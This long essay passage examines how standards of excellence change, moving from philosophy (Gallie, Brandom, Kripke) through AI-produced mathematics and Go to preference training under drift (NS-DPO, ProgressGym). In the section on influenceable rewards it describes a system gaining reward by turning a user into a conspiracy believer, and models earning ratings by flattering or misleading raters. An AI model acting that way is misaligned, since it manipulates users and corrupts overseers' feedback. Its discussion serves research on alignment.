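Practitioners can disagree about a standard for centuries without any of them being confused. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie imagined a sport, rather like skittles, in which the champions are the team that plays best, and nobody adds up the season's scores. The teams have different ideas of what playing best means. One relies on speed and another on swerve. Supporters try to win one another over. The public treats the team with the most support as the champions for now, while supporters of the other teams go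 on calling their own team the true champions.

Gallie thought that art and democracy were concepts of this kind. Two of his conditions for calling a concept "essentially contested" distinguish the dispute from a confusion over words. All sides must trace their view back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and competition between them must plausibly sustain or develop what was good in that exemplar. The two schools of novelists, for example, might both claim George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, the plot school for the way its stories interlock and the voice school for its narrator. Each school would have to keep writing better novels to defend its claim.

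On this account, a right revision develops the exemplar's achievement. Gallie offered no general principle for deciding which side had done so and doubted that one existed, but he denied that this makes the dispute irrational. A novelist may see some force in an argument for voice without being converted by it, and the same argument may give a wavering reader good reason to change sides. But a beginner can't tell from this which school to join.

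### Brandom on judges and precedents

The philosopher Robert Brandom, drawing on Hegel, compares people who apply a concept to common-law judges. These judges work from earlier decisions rather than a statute. None of those decisions exactly matches the new case, and each judge has to work out the principle behind them.

Suppose a prize jury has to decide whether a comic book can be a great novel. One juror points out that Dickens published *The Pickwick Papers* with illustrations. Another replies that the pictures were incidental, since readers still admire the book without them. Whichever view prevails, the jury will have decided something about Dickens as well as about comics. Later juries can follow that precedent or argue that it rests on a misreading of Dickens.

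Jurors are therefore bound by precedents but also have some power to settle what those precedents meant, and later jurors will judge how well they used that power. No verdict is final, because there will always be later jurors. This partly solves the puzzle of deferring to a standard that will change, because a learner can be faithful to past verdicts and still alter the standard by applying it to something new.

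A clever judge can make almost any decision look like the natural outcome of earlier ones. Brandom knows that such reconstructions present the past as progress towards the present, and he thinks people need them to make sense of what they are doing. But a later judge may also be wrong. The United States Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and did not reject it in public schools until 1954. In the years between, judges could apply the precedent carefully and still be unjust. Brandom explains whom a judge answers to, but he doesn't give the next judge a way to tell a good reconstruction from one that is merely clever.

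### Grietzer and Tao on work that leads to good work

In his 2026 essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer looks at what excellent work causes. He builds on an account of good mathematics by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many qualities that a piece of mathematics can have, such as elegance, rigour and strong results, and a piece may have some but not others. But he noticed that mathematics that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to mathematics that is good in several others. He suggested that the very best work is "part of a greater mathematical story".

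Grietzer generalises this to other practices. Excellent work builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to more. It usually has some simpler virtues, such as clear exposition, and doing it helps practitioners understand the standard better. He compares excellence to health. A healthy tiger tends to still be healthy five minutes later, because its body maintains itself. A condition without this tendency would not be health, though the tendency doesn't define a tiger's health, since healthy people have it too.

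Grietzer concludes that a holistic quality like Tao's is valuable in itself, not only as a means to clear expositions and strong theorems. If one quality keeps producing so many others that people already valued separately, mathematicians who care about it have probably noticed something real. By extension, a revision is right if work that meets the new standard leads to more good work, of more kinds, than work that met the old one.

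Fads and closed sects also reproduce themselves. A sect's members write commentaries on the founder, which lead to more commentaries, and they all feel they understand the doctrine better. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" promote themselves. His best defence is Tao's observation that mathematics that is good in one sense leads to mathematics that is good in *other* senses. Commentaries that lead only to more commentaries don't meet that condition. But the sect may call obscurity depth and repetition rigour, so that its virtues all seem to support one another. People outside the sect must therefore be able to recognise at least some of the qualities, much as anyone could see the key in Hume's wine cask.

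In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the *abc* conjecture, a deep statement in number theory about sums of whole numbers, in several hundred pages of unfamiliar theory. A small group accepted the proof and built on it, but most number theorists did not. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought small changes could not repair. Most of the follow-up work came from inside the group, which did not refute the proof but gave outsiders little reason to trust it.

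The opposite error is also possible. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas had little influence on biology for more than thirty years because few biologists noticed them. Grietzer can reply that good work only *tends* to produce more good work, and that this depends on people reading it. But then practitioners may have to wait decades to find out whether a revision was right.

### When the whole community agrees

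All four accounts rely on practitioners' later judgments about whether a crisis is over, who has developed the exemplar, what a precedent meant and which later work is excellent. If correctness is nothing more than what the community agrees on, the community can never be wrong, whatever changes it accepts.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drew an argument from Wittgenstein that seems to lead there. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which works like this:

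- x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

If she was following the sceptic's rule rather than addition, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both rules. She may remember telling herself to count the two groups together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about her settles which rule she was following. Because her answers agree with theirs, other people say that she means addition.

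A community can check one member's judgment against everyone else's, but has nothing against which to check the judgment they all share. Kripke warned against concluding that the right answer to a sum is by definition whatever most people would say. In a 1980 book on Wittgenstein, Crispin Wright accepted something close to the troubling conclusion that a community has no authority beyond itself to answer to, and so no standard to meet.

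John McDowell replied in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) that this would abolish correctness for individuals too, because they could only agree or disagree with others. He traced the problem to the assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Each interpretation would then need another, in a regress much like Ryle's. Wittgenstein had written that there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation. On McDowell's reading, a person trained in arithmetic can simply see that 68 and 57 make 125. She could not see this without the training, and the training would be impossible unless people mostly agreed. But she sees a fact about numbers, not about what other people would say, so a whole roomful of people can get a sum wrong by the rule they all follow.

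In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method failed. Mathematicians say the proof was always wrong, by standards they already held in 1879. If correctness were only agreement, the proof would have been correct until 1890.

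McDowell explains how a community can be wrong, but he doesn't explain how its members could find out. Heawood could show mathematicians a map on which Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem failed, but someone who thinks the voice school has misunderstood the novel can only ask its members to read again. Two groups with different training may each report that they simply *see* which novel is better.

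### The four-colour theorem and the idea of a proof

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, with the help of a computer. Their argument begins by supposing that some maps need five colours and taking the smallest of them. It then has two parts:

1. Any such map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries.
2. If a map contains one of these arrangements, one can shrink the map, colour the smaller one with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original.

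So the smallest map that needs five colours cannot exist. A computer spent over a thousand hours on the second part, which no one could check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed the idea of proof, because they were relying on something like an experiment.

By MacIntyre's test, accepting computer-assisted proof was a revision. Mathematicians had been trying to solve the four color problem since 1852, and the new method solved it. The method also helps to explain why earlier attempts failed, since people lose track of arguments with hundreds of cases. In 1981 a student checking part of Appel and Haken's work found an error in the part done by hand. The new method is also continuous with the old, because every step is still a deduction.

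Georges Gonthier went further in 2005 by putting the whole proof into a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier steps. Readers no longer have to check the cases, but they do have to trust the program and make sure that the statement it verified is the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians who agreed that the proof was acceptable could still disagree about its value, and many were still disappointed because it gave them little idea why four colours are enough.

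### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions to 63% of the 372. About 42% come with a complete certificate from Lean, a proof assistant. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

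Somebody still has to confirm that each certified statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues write that nobody had yet done this for the collection. The accompanying paper may also contain a different argument from the one Lean checked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but even if it does, a mathematician who studies the paper is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

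Even a perfect match would not show that a result is important, since Lean can certify 1,000,003 + 2 = 1,000,005 as readily as a great theorem. Leech and colleagues therefore rate the main results separately for significance, formal proof, originality and whether they make further work possible. One manuscript's claimed result is that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, so this would mean that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, the prediction is about 5 × 10⁷⁷ and the error would be at most around 10⁷⁰. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented if true, and it has a Lean proof, but they are unsure how original its methods are.

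If such proofs hold up, they meet the part of MacIntyre's test about solving old problems. They do less to explain why earlier mathematicians failed. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Mathematicians will know from such a proof that their methods fell short, but they won't know how until somebody rewrites it more clearly.

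Mathematicians are also divided about what mathematics is for, much as Gallie would expect. In a declaration signed in September and published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that mass production of results could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, said that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

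Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He thinks having both has been good for the subject and does not want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong. He still shares much with the signatories. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven, failing, and learning a good deal about sequences from the attempt. Both sides can cite that kind of struggle with a famous problem as a model. They disagree about whether the solution or the learning matters more, a choice mathematicians hardly ever had to make until recently.

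Both sides can cite the four-colour theorem as a precedent. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind places AI in a long sequence of changes to what counts as a valid proof, which already includes computer-assisted proofs and human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. On that reading, mathematicians decades ago stopped requiring that a person be able to survey a whole proof. But Appel and Haken devised the proof's strategy themselves and left only the casework to a machine, so a critic can argue that the precedent covers only long proofs whose *plan* somebody understands. On Brandom's account, later mathematicians will settle which reading was right when they decide what to teach and build on.

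There is some early evidence for Grietzer's test, which concerns further work. Leech and colleagues, who include Grietzer, point to an outside paper that already builds on the zeta result and to four other manuscripts in the release that cite it. The outside paper is better evidence, because a model that cites its own work could be alone in valuing it. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), reports that a favourite technique of his appears in the solutions to two problems he considers as different as problems can be. This suggests that the model builds on earlier mathematics, and Sauer may learn something about his own technique from it. After a few weeks, it is impossible to tell whether people will produce more good mathematics as a result.

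Money and status affected the release. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have used mathematics as marketing, and OpenAI says it tried the most famous problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". But the pressure predates AI companies. In a response that Proofs and Prompts published with Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan notes that universities have long counted papers and citations, and finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it.

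A company's motives can affect which problems people regard as important and how much of the work others get to judge, though they cannot make a valid proof invalid. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other mathematicians cannot yet judge whether it is correct or what it is worth.

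### How Go players changed their minds

Go players went through a similar upheaval but had a much clearer way to settle it. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its successors often invaded a corner very early, a move teachers had long discouraged because it gives the opponent a strong position facing the centre. Within a few years, professionals were playing it regularly.

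*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a strong Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. Players made markedly better decisions after AlphaGo appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and those new moves became better on average.

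The program that graded the moves was similar to the ones players had been studying, so players could gain marks just by copying those programs. Professionals' results against one another can't show a general improvement either, because if they all improve equally, the average player still wins half the time. But anyone who doubts the early corner invasion can play against people who use it and see who wins.

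Game results can also prove the programs wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading program, by exploiting a blind spot. The rules determine who won, so no one had to judge whether the opponent's odd style was good Go.

Go players could easily test their revision because AlphaGo changed their beliefs about how to win, not the aim of the game. In MacIntyre's terms, it extended their powers without changing their conception of the end. Mathematicians have something like a win when Lean accepts a proof, but they have no rules for deciding which theorems are worth proving. Go is partly open-ended too, since some players value a game for its beauty or for the character of the person playing. The new style's higher win rate will not change the mind of a player who misses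 the older one.

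## Training on judgments that change over time

Suppose engineers had asked Go teachers to compare opening moves every year from 2008 to 2020. At first most would have marked down an early corner invasion, but by 2020 many would have approved of it. A reward model trained on all the comparisons would score the move somewhere in between, which matches neither the teachers' opinion in 2008 nor their opinion in 2020.

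### Why ordinary training reads change as noise

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one score and ignores when each verdict was made. Engineers fit the scores by minimizing the total penalty for verdicts that the scores predict badly, and this total doesn't depend on the order of the verdicts. A verdict from 2008 therefore counts as much as one from 2020. If the two verdicts disagree about the same pair of moves, the model can represent the disagreement only as chance, by moving the scores closer together.

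Take tailors who compare two styles of funeral jacket, a looser style A and a closer-fitting style B. For 50 months, 20% of them prefer B. Then opinion changes, and for the next 10 months 80% prefer it. If the tailors give the same number of verdicts each month, B's overall support is

(50 × .2 + 10 × .8) / 60 = .30

The estimate would have been the same if the tailors' support for B had stayed at 30% throughout. Collecting more verdicts from the same 60 months would only make the engineers more confident in it.

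Reinforcement learning then amplifies the error. If a language model starts out equally likely to suggest either style, training with the usual penalty at a strength of 0.1 would leave it suggesting B about once in 4,800 responses, even though four in five tailors prefer B by then.

### Giving newer verdicts more weight

Statisticians had already adapted the Bradley–Terry model to sports tournaments, where a team can get stronger or weaker. In the adapted version, an item has a score r(A, t) that depends on the time t:

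P(A preferred at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A, t) − r(B, t)])

Engineers could fit separate scores for every month, but each set would then rest on a single month's verdicts. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, fit only the present scores and let older verdicts count for less. If T is the present, a verdict from time t gets the weight

γ^(T−t−1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The latest verdicts, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1. Those from the step before have a weight of γ, then γ², and so on.

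With γ = .8, the weights of the last 10 months add up to about 4.46, and those of all 60 months to about 5. The months after the change therefore have 89% of the total weight, and B's estimated support is .89 × .8 + .11 × .2, or about 74%. This is how three choices of weight compare:

| Weighting | Estimated support for B | Effective sample | Months after the change before the estimate reaches 50% |
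|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 60 months | 50 |
| γ = .95 | 45% | about 36 months | 13 |
| γ = .8 | 74% | about 9 months | 4 |

The effective sample is the number of equally weighted months that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. A small effective sample makes it easier to mistake random variation for a real change. If the tailors gave only one verdict a month and B's true support stayed at 40%, equal weighting would wrongly put B ahead about 6% of the time. This would rise to about 11% with γ = .95 and to more than a quarter with γ = .8.

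A single γ also applies to everything the tailors judge. Their idea of a straight seam may not have changed in a century, but a γ low enough to track changes in how they think a jacket should fit also discards most of the evidence about seams.

The estimate does not depend on why the tailors changed their minds. They may have noticed that a loose jacket rides up when a mourner lifts the coffin, which would be a reason to revise the standard, or they may have copied a jacket from a popular film. With γ = .8, the estimate is 74% in both cases.

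### The NS-DPO method and its guarantee

Son and colleagues build this weighting into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes a response's score from the language model itself. If π(A) is the probability that the model now gives to response A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the original model gave it, the score is

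s(A) = β ln[π(A) / π₀(A)]

A response scores highly if training has made it much more likely than it was. The number β again controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Training adjusts the model so that the differences between these scores fit the judges' choices. In non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, each comparison in which a judge preferred A to B adds

−γ^(T−t−1) × ln P(A preferred)

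to the total that training tries to reduce, where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula with s(A) and s(B) as the scores. If γ were 1, this would be ordinary DPO. With γ at .95, a comparison from 14 steps ago counts about half as much as one from the last step.

Son and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one, judged by the current standard. The limit grows with the square root of the total drift in the standard and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. So halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, while the usual methods for a fixed standard need only four times as many.

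The proof assumes that the engineers know an upper limit on the total drift, which they need to choose γ. It also assumes that every time step supplies a similar amount of data, so getting many more comparisons requires waiting, during which the standard can drift further. If it drifts at a constant rate, the total drift grows as fast as the number of comparisons, and the limit on the error rises instead of falling. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for a standard that changes and then settles.

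The proof also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Only the weights can change over time, so the guarantee, like Abbeel and Ng's, doesn't cover judges who come to value a quality that isn't among those features.

### Testing it on simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated the drift in all their experiments. This let them control when the preferences changed and by how much, but no judge in the experiments changed her mind.

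The simplest test was an artificial problem with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The preferences changed gradually during the middle third. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the final preferences correctly with any γ from .5 to .97. Another method, which discarded comparisons made before a cutoff, eventually did about as well with a well-chosen cutoff, but it needed more training and was more sensitive to the cutoff than NS-DPO was to γ.

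They then trained Llama-2-7B, an older and fairly small language model, on survey answers about global issues. The answers for the first 33 steps came from the United States, those for the last 33 came from a second country (Germany, Japan or Brazil), and the steps in between mixed the two. NS-DPO chose the answer preferred in the second country in over 60% of new comparisons, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each question and using ordinary DPO made little difference, apparently because the model did not learn to use that information.

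In another test, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. When the switch came late and the two reward models labelled most pairs differently, ordinary DPO mainly learned the old preferences, and NS-DPO beat it by as much as 20 points. When there was no switch, the two methods did equally well.

A similar test switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. Here, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which gives about .91 for a switch at step 51 and .76 for one at step 81. Engineers training on real judgments would have to guess when the change happened or first find it in the data.

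These results are good evidence that NS-DPO can follow a large and lasting change. But the survey data switches from American to German answers without anyone changing their mind, so it contains no reasons for the change. The experiments also did not include a temporary change, such as a passing fashion.

### When people are asked the same question again

The HealthBench physicians judged each case only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people the same questions more than once. They showed members of the public two imaginary kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes.

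Participants did up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over as long as two weeks. Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the facts in a new order. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 of these completed all five.

When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who considered more facts changed their answers more often, as did people who thought for longer.

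Keswani and colleagues infer from these patterns that the changes were not just random noise. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts much the same pattern for people whose standards never change. Under that model, if someone's scores for two patients differ by 2.75, she will pick the lower-scoring one 6% of the time, and if they differ by 1.39, she will pick it 20% of the time. Harder choices have smaller gaps, so her answers to them will vary more.

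The models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each person's answers one session at a time give better evidence of real change. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−.12). Many people also came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired and wanted a quick way to finish. Keswani and colleagues note that an engineer might want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but it's impossible to tell from the choices alone which it was.

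People with less stable judgments were also harder to predict. The study compared 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable with 147 people for whom both were more stable. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the less stable group. The difference was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on all participants' answers together, but this model was less accurate for everyone. In three of four tests, predictions for the less stable group also got clearly worse as more questions passed since training.

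Keswani and colleagues mention Son's weighting as a possible method for legitimate changes in judgment and suggest noise-tolerant training for arbitrary ones. An engineer would have to know which kind of change had occurred before choosing a method. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions within two weeks. Transplant surgeons who revise their priorities over ten years might have better reasons for doing so and might be able to explain them.

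### Whose verdict counts when the system can change it?

So far the tailors have changed their minds without a machine influencing them. But a widely used system, such as Cursor's Tab, may change what its users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical framework in which each action can change both a person's situation and the standard by which he judges it.

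In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original standard, each showing is worth −100. The first one turns him into a believer, and by a believer's standard each showing is worth +100. If the system adds up the rating Bob gives each showing at the time, three showings come to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats the 0 it gets for leaving him alone. The system therefore has an incentive to convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

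The total depends on which Bob does the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| How to rate what the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Each step, by the standard the person holds at that moment | It can pay to change him into someone easier to please |
| Everything, by the standard he holds at the end | The system has even more freedom to change him |
| Everything, by the standard he held at the start | He may be stuck with a standard he would have outgrown |
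| Each step, by the standard he would have held without the system | The system gets no credit for improving his standard, and may still influence him badly |
| Each step as he rates it then, provided his standard develops as it would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only the next step, as he rates it then | The system may offer clickbait, and cannot plan |
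| Everything, by one standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Allow only what every standard he might hold rates at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only thing that qualifies |

Existing methods already favour some of these answers, whether or not their designers meant them to. Video recommenders rewarded for clicks are close to the first. Ordinary training on comparisons resembles rating by the final standard, since raters judge a response after reading it. A model can therefore earn higher ratings by flattering or misleading them. Son and colleagues describe NS-DPO as closest to rating by the initial standard and by a chosen one, because it gives the most weight to the latest preferences in the data and then applies them to people in the future.

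Regular retraining would not necessarily help Bob, because once he is a believer he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Giving recent verdicts more weight could make matters worse, because it would reduce the weight of the verdicts he gave before the system had much influence on him.

Carroll and colleagues also show that the arithmetic alone doesn't determine whether an influence is bad, because the influence seems welcome in some of their other examples with the same mathematical structure. Learning to enjoy Bartók's late quartets could be another example. A beginner may rate the first few evenings at −100 and, once she has learned to hear the music, rate every later one at +100. A system that optimises her ratings step by step will play her the quartets for the same reason that it shows Bob conspiracy theories. The cautious rule in the last row of the table would forbid both, because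 her original standard rates the quartets below silence, and so it would also rule out much of musical education.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula gives the right answer in every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory for doing so.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that the cautious rule asks for too much. Any system that people use for long will affect what they want, and some influence is the point of using it. They propose that a system should increase a person's well-being as far as it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change her. They suggest five:

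- *Inner coherence*: the system should not set her passing wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: she should not look back at the end and wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone otherwise.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
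- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less the system knows about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Suppose support for closer-fitting jackets would rise by 1 point a month without the system, and rises by 6 with it. The gap is 5 points after one month, 10 after two, and so on. To limit the system's influence, Kanwal and Tran would add up these gaps and set a budget for the total. A budget of 200 would run out in the ninth month, when the total reaches 225. A further limit caps the gap at any one time.

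A budget like this measures how much people change, but not in what direction. A teacher who persuades a class to like Bartók uses it up as fast as an advertiser who persuades the same class to like a brand of shoes. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by letting the comparison vary, so an educational system might be measured against a human tutor instead of against no teaching, but someone then has to decide how much a good tutor should change her pupils.

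The other limits may not separate good changes in taste from bad ones either. After his conversion, Bob could look back and approve of everything that happened to him. Concern for factual accuracy would protect him from false conspiracy theories, but Kanwal and Tran apply that limit only to errors of fact, and a reader who has come to prefer cliffhangers to characters hasn't necessarily made such an error.

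Kanwal and Tran sketch a framework but report no experiments, and they leave open how to measure most of its terms. They accept that the framework requires further decisions about which changes count as improvements, and they want designers to state those decisions openly. This is reasonable, but it doesn't answer MacIntyre's and Gallie's questions about good reasons.

### Learning from nine centuries of change

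In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to give machines a history of changes in moral standards to learn from, such as the change in attitudes that accompanied the abolition of slavery. They fear that AI systems trained on present opinion will help entrench its mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on that century's writing. These 18 models stand in for people of the past, who can't answer questions. To compare two models, the researchers asked each one thousands of moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, which measure things such as how readily the model breaks one moral rule to keep another. They then measured how similar the two sets of numbers were.

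ProgressGym has three tasks, and a learner moves through the centuries one at a time in each:

1. *Follow*: keep up with the values of the current century.
2. *Predict*: see only the preferences up to the current century, and come close to the values of later ones.
3. *Coevolve*: influence the stand-ins while learning from them, without holding them back from the values that people later adopted.

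The Coevolve task simulates influence by training the stand-in partly on the learner's output, so it can imitate a feedback loop in which a machine learns people's opinions and then repeats them until they become harder to change.

Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. One retrains the learner on each century's preferences as they arrive. The other projects the recent trend forward and trains on the projection. For example, if support for a rule had gone from 20% to 30% and then 40%, the learner might train as if it were 50%. These are the best scores each approach achieved with DPO. Higher is better, but scores for different tasks are not comparable.

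| Approach | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Project a simple trend | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Project a more complex trend | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Projecting the trend did not improve prediction here, though that was its purpose. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the more complex projection did best at both following and predicting. But in the Coevolve task, both kinds of projection damaged the learner's ability to follow instructions so badly that Qiu and colleagues could not score it. They call all these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

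The models may also be poor stand-ins for people of earlier centuries. Llama 3 had already been trained on a vast amount of modern text, so its thirteenth-century version started with information about later periods. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and that the historical texts, nearly all in English, have little cultural variety.

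The definition of progress is a deeper problem. To avoid deciding which values are better, Qiu and colleagues score a learner by how close it comes to the values that followed. If people had grown crueller over these nine centuries, a learner that anticipated the cruelty would have scored well. ProgressGym can therefore test whether a learner follows or predicts changes in values, but not whether it can tell improvement from decline.

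Trends also give little warning that a field's aims will change. A learner that extended the trend in medieval pictures of saints would probably have predicted increasingly delicate icons, not portraits.

In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey of methods for training AI systems to act on human values, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still list drift as a problem for future work. Much of the drift that concerns them is a model gradually losing behaviour its developers gave it. They want training to protect such behaviour, which makes sense for a safety rule. But a method that protects a model's old taste in jackets from bad influences may also prevent the model from changing that taste when given a good argument.

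Dated judgments from people who know a practice would be a more direct test than simulated history. Journals and prize juries accumulate such judgments over decades. Researchers could train a model on a journal's decisions up to 2005, add later decisions a year at a time, and measure how soon its predictions reflected a change in the editors' standards, such as a new willingness to accept longer proofs. The test would need to cover many years. Tong and colleagues' citation judge remained accurate on papers published in the year after its training data ended, but a field's taste may hardly change in a year.

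### Can a method represent the reason for a change?

NS-DPO records when a judge gave a verdict, but not why. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, a person's state can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, but the framework describes changes between states only by their probability. It would not distinguish an argument from a bribe that was equally likely to change someone's mind. ProgressGym lets a learner ask its stand-ins any question, so in principle the learner could ask for their reasons, but the methods that Qiu and colleagues tested learn only from choices between pairs of responses.

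Kanwal and Tran come closest, because they track a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. If a tailor gives up loose jackets after learning that customers find them uncomfortable, their framework could in principle trace the change to a new belief. It has no obvious way to represent a tailor who learns no new facts but comes to see something in a jacket that he had missed.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that engineers need to collect people's reasons along with their choices. They asked the participants who finished all five sessions how they had made their decisions. The answers usefully describe the standard a person ended with, but to learn about a change in that standard, engineers would also need to ask what had seemed wrong with the earlier one.

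Giving a machine the judges' reasons would help it predict what they will do next. Suppose two journal editors, Anna and Ben, both begin to accept long proofs in the same month. Anna has realised that some good theorems have no short proof, while Ben is copying a rival journal. Their past decisions are identical, so NS-DPO would learn the same increased preference for long proofs from each. Then somebody submits a long proof of a theorem that already has a short one. Anna will probably reject it, and Ben will accept it if he thinks the rival would. A model given their reasons could predict both decisions.

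The editors' choices on a case like this would also reveal the difference to a model that had never been told their reasons. But such cases may be rare in the records, and an engineer who wanted to construct them would first have to think of the reasons the editors might have. She also could not rely on the editors' explanations alone. Ben might sincerely say that he accepts long proofs because some theorems need them, then accept a long proof of a theorem that didn't need one.
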